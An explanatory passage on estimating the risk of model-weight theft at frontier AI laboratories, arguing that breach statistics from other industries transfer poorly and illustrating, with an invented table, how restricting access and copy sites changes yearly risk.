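In addition, "members" are accounts in a company's GitHub organization, not employees, so a company with 28 members might have several hundred staff. A leaked secret could let an attacker in, but it is not itself a breach. Wiz warned that some of the secrets could expose training data or private models, but a leaked key does no harm if the company cancels it before anyone uses it.

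### What carries over

The mechanisms behind the figures, such as gaps in a control's coverage and intruders spreading through connected systems, should work much the same way at a laboratory as at a bank.

The biases also carry over, and some get stronger. Laboratories get more press coverage than almost any other kind of company, so minor incidents are more likely to become public. Theft of a design secret is less likely to come out, because the thief stays quiet and the law may not require the victim to disclose it. A list of known incidents at laboratories will therefore tend to overrepresent harmless ones relative to serious ones.

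At frontier AI laboratories too, more people and systems probably lead to more breaches of some kind, and more money probably leads to better controls. It is much less clear which effect is stronger, because the figures for comparing them come from other kinds of company facing other kinds of attacker.

Those figures should not be applied to frontier laboratories. Cyentia's 14% to 22% for companies with similar revenue covers publicly known incidents of any severity, almost none of which would affect model weights. The exponent of 0.6 describes breaches of personal data at listed companies. A laboratory can make a better estimate by counting what exposes its weights, such as the people with access and the sites with copies. In an invented example, each person with access has a 0.02% chance a year of causing a theft, and each site with a copy has a 0.2% chance.

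| | Employees | People with access | Sites with a copy | Yearly risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2,000 | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| After growth, nothing restricted | 6,000 | 150 | 15 | 6% |
| After growth, access restricted | 6,000 | 50 | 15 | 4% |
| After growth, access and sites restricted | 6,000 | 50 | 5 | 2% |

An exponent of 0.6 would predict that tripling the headcount raises the risk 1.9-fold in all three cases, but here the increase ranges from none to threefold, depending on the laboratory's own choices. The 0.02% and the 0.2% are hard to estimate because there are no public data on them. Even without good estimates, the laboratory can see that hiring 4,000 people who can't reach the weights adds comparatively little risk, and that an extra site adds as much as ten extra people with access if the ratio between the two rates is about right.
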